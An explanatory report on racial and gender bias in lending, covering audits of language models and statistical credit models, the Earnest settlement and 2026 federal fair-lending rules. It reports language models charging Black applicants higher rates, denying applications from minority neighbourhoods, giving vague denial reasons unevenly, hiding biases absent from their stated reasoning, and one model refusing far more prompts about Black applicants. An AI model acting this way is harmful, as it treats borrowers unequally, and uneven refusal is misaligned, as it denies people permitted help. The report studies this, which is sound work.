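
*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026) compares the interest rates lenders charged on 1,000 American mortgages from 2022 with the rates suggested by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The study matched the mortgages to the borrowers' real credit scores and controlled for those scores, debt relative to income, and loan size relative to home value.

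| How much more Black borrowers paid than White borrowers (percentage points) | No controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 0.150 | 0.033 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race not given | 0.303 | 0.055 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race given | 0.680 | 0.427 |

The controls account for about four fifths of the gap in the first two rows, but most of the gap remains in the third. The loans are the same in every row, so GPT-4 Turbo must have responded to race itself.

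A near-zero gap doesn't prove that lenders treated everyone equally. The real lenders' gap of 0.033 points has a margin of error of about 0.14 points, so the true gap could still be as large as the original 0.150. The sample also contains only approved loans, so it can't show whom the lenders turned away.

A gap that remains after controlling for known risks isn't proof of discrimination, since the lender may have known something the auditor didn't. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential data on mortgage applications. Credit scores and other observed risks explained most of the racial gap in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. They concluded that risks missing from their data explained at least some of the remainder. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, however, reports that minority borrowers had less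 access to loans than otherwise identical White borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer, though the difference in cost was close to zero.

Bartlett and colleagues (2022) got around the problem of unobserved risk by examining mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that take on the risk of default for a fee. The fee depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Lenders therefore have little reason to charge borrowers with the same figures different rates for risk, yet Black and Latino borrowers paid more than comparable borrowers. Replacing loan officers with software did not by itself remove the gap. Online lenders had gaps similar to those of other lenders on these loans and smaller gaps on some government-insured loans.

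### When the credit factors mislead

An auditor can also control for too much, which may have been a problem in the Apple Card investigation. For example, a lender might mark applicants down because many former students of their college have defaulted on loans. An auditor who compares only applicants from colleges with the same default rate will miss any racial gap this rule causes.

An alternative test compares the lender's predictions with how borrowers repaid. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applies it to about 80,000 personal loans from an American online platform whose software made every decision. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian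 borrowers. The platform therefore seems to have charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little.

The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute model from the same inputs. The substitute overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, and would have lowered approval rates for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised them for women by 1.5. A lender could not lawfully use such a model, because deciding by race or sex is disparate treatment. Requiring lenders to ignore these traits can therefore conflict with pricing each group's loans accurately.

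The profit test covers only people who received loans. A lender that wrongly refused many Black applicants but priced the remaining loans correctly would pass the test. The platform also had to infer borrowers' race and sex, largely from their names, which could hide part of a racial gap.

### Thin credit files

A model can disadvantage a group simply because it has less data on the group's members. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the applicants have a 4% risk of default and half have a 16% risk. A model correctly sorts applicants into "safer" and "riskier" 90% of the time in the first group, whose members have long credit files, but only 60% of the time in the second, whose members have short ones.

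| Model's verdict (invented figures) | Actual default rate, long files | Actual default rate, short files |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| Riskier | 14.8% | 11.2% |

If the lender accepts a risk of up to 8%, it approves half of the first group and nobody in the second, although both groups repay equally well. The model has too little information to separate the second group's safe borrowers from the risky ones, so it places everyone in that group near the average risk of 10%. The gap arises even though the model has learned no stereotype. If the lender raised its limit to 12%, it would approve everyone in the second group and still only half of the first.

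Blattner and Nelson, in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), found that credit scores predicted default less precisely for historically under-served groups in the United States. The main cause was limited information in their credit files, not a poor fit between the scoring model and the data. They estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approvals. To solve this problem, lenders would need better information, perhaps including rent payment records. Deleting proxies for race would not solve it.

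### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be about equally accurate and still make different decisions. In the audit by Coots and colleagues, adding race and gender to the model barely changed its accuracy. The chance that it would rank a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid rose from 0.665 to 0.667. Yet the approval rate for Black applicants changed by 3 percentage points.

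That alternative is unlawful, but a lender can drop an input, add a new one or retrain with different settings, then compare the results. Suppose a model approves 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants. When the lender drops the college default rate, the model approves 60% and 48%, and its accuracy score falls from 0.700 to 0.698. The lender would struggle to justify the original model if the second one did equally well on new applicants.

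Improving accuracy alone may not narrow a gap between groups. Fuster and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. The researchers attributed this mainly to the new models' greater flexibility in fitting the data, and less to their ability to infer a borrower's race. Like the study by Bartlett and colleagues, this one examined statistical models, so it provides no direct evidence about chatbots.

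### Language models given loan applications

Researchers can test a language model without statistical controls by changing only a cue to group membership in an application, as in the hiring audits. Results vary widely, partly because the studies use different models and cues.

The newest models in these tests mostly show small gaps in favour of women and minorities. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Five approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured ethnic minorities by up to 6.0 points. The study reports only biases that the models seldom mentioned in their written reasoning, so a model with no reported gap may still have treated the groups unequally.

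The same study found that approval rates from Google's two Gemma 3 models were 3.3 to 4.8 percentage points higher for applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English. An audit limited to race and sex would miss this bias. A preference for fluent English could work against immigrants even if the model ignored their nationality.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested one of those Gemma models on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had identical credit details, but one had a name that suggested a Black applicant and the other a name that suggested a White applicant. The model approved both groups at similar rates and was about equally confident in its decisions.

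#### The applicant's neighbourhood

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) changed the neighbourhood instead of the name and found large gaps against minorities. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and made a second version of each, set in a mostly White area with a similar average income in the same metropolitan region. The prompt stated the minority percentage of the area's population. Four small open models then approved or denied each version.

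In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0% of the same applications when they came from White areas. The table shows the average gap in denial rates across five states and three minority groups, with and without an added instruction.

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
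|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 points | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

None of the instructions reduced the gap in every model. A milder instruction to make fair and lawful decisions raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points.

Several features of the test probably enlarged these gaps. The prompts included no credit scores, so the models had little information besides income, debt and the neighbourhood. Real lenders had rejected all the applications, so many may have been borderline cases in which a small influence can change the decision. Agarwal and colleagues also used a chat format that most of the models were not trained on, which could have made the instructions less effective. The experiment shows that these models can use a neighbourhood's racial make-up against an applicant, but the size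 of the effect may not carry over to a lender's own system.

The stated reasons for denial showed a bias that the decisions did not. Mistral had almost no gap in denials, but among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of those from Hispanic areas and 7.7% of those from White areas. That reason gives an applicant nothing specific to correct or dispute. Llama Open Finance cited credit history more often in some minority areas, although the prompt contained no credit history.

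#### When the model is told the applicant's race

The best-known experiment of this kind is the original part of the Bowen project, which Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) first reported under the same title. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications, made six versions of each by combining two races with three credit scores, and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo. In later versions they replaced the stated race with a name or a city. The dagger marks a gap that could be due to chance.

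| Cue that the applicant is Black | Fewer approvals (points) | Higher interest rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City | 0.3† | 0.06 |

When applications stated the applicant's race, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a White applicant to have the same chance of approval. The gap in approval rates was wider for weaker applications, at 13.3 percentage points for applicants with low credit scores.

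Whether this amplifies human bias depends on the cue. The 8.5-point gap is several times the 1 to 2 points that Bhutta and colleagues could not explain in real lenders' denials. The gap for names is within that range. Lenders are not allowed to use race in their decisions, so the results for names and cities are more realistic.

Adding the instruction "You should use no bias in making this decision" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction that named the fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. These instructions worked better than those in the neighbourhood study, perhaps because a line that states the applicant's race is easy to identify and ignore.

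Bowen and colleagues also tested seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but two showed no clear gap in approvals and one approved everybody. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. Comparing only approval rates would miss those refusals. All these models date from 2023 or 2024. Results from 2025 models suggest the pattern has since weakened or reversed, at least in tests that use names or stated traits.

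### What lenders use language models for

Public accounts describe language models helping with loan applications, but they don't document one making the final decision alone. Tripathy and Buckmann note that using language models on their own to model credit risk is not standard, and that they usually predict less accurately than established methods on data in tables.

TD Bank has an AI agent that completes mortgage applications in minutes instead of the usual 15 hours, according to American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*. Its tasks include checking identity documents and searching long files for key facts. PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist* reports that Better.com's voice agent handled nearly 100,000 mortgage calls a month in 2025 and resolved about a third of borrowers' inquiries without human help. Rocket Mortgage has described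 a platform that uses several language models, according to WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026). Fannie Mae added machine learning to its widely used underwriting software in January 2026, but WTOP does not describe this as a language model. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of 38% of lenders using AI in 2024, which also covers AI other than language models.

A model that only prepares a loan file can still affect the outcome. *MortarBench* (2026) tests AI agents on mortgage work, including reading bank statements. The test included payments labelled only with the type of transfer and a name. Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude classified payments with Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese names as foreign in all 120 cases. On average, the models tested classified payments with non-English names as foreign 58.3 percentage points more often than those with English names. The researchers'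 own agent reduced this gap to 33.1 points. If a lender asks for extra documents about foreign payments, some applicants would face more delay because of the names of the people who paid them, and an audit of the final decisions might not reveal the model's role.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over what the state called "Unlawful Practices Through AI Use". The state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations and the terms. Earnest denied all the allegations and settled without admitting them, and no court tested the evidence.

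Until September 2017, Earnest scored applicants for student loan refinancing with the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. The Attorney General's main allegation about race was that using this rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were not citizens and had no green card, without considering whether they could repay.

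The refinancing model was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen, so the case is not evidence about language models. The settlement's term "Artificial Intelligence Model" covers any algorithmic tool Earnest used for automated lending decisions. Until 2018, underwriters could override the scores, and the Attorney General alleged that similar applicants sometimes received different outcomes as a result. Earnest then allegedly designed a later model at least partly to replicate such decisions. That could have passed on a human bias, but the settlement gives no approval rates by race, so readers cannot tell whether the software enlarged or reduced it.

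Earnest allegedly gave some rejected applicants the wrong explanation because employees had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu, and when the real one wasn't listed, they picked another.

Earnest agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and college rankings, to test its models every year, and to use models whose decisions people can interpret. It must also keep each application's inputs, prediction, decision and price, along with the borrower's repayment history. An auditor could use those records to run most of the tests described above, but the settlement doesn't require Earnest to publish them.

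### Federal rules in late 2026

The Massachusetts case relied partly on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now says doesn't cover disparate impact. The Bureau published its rule in April 2026 after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell. It had already stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and enforcement, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes. Intentional discrimination in lending remains illegal.

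Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington on May 27, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for bias and expect to lose business. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed the second suit on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the law.

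Mortgage applicants can instead bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Bureau's rule doesn't change. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has interpreted the Act to allow these claims. Someone refused a credit card or a student loan generally can't use the Fair Housing Act, and would have to rely on state law or persuade a court that the Bureau has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.
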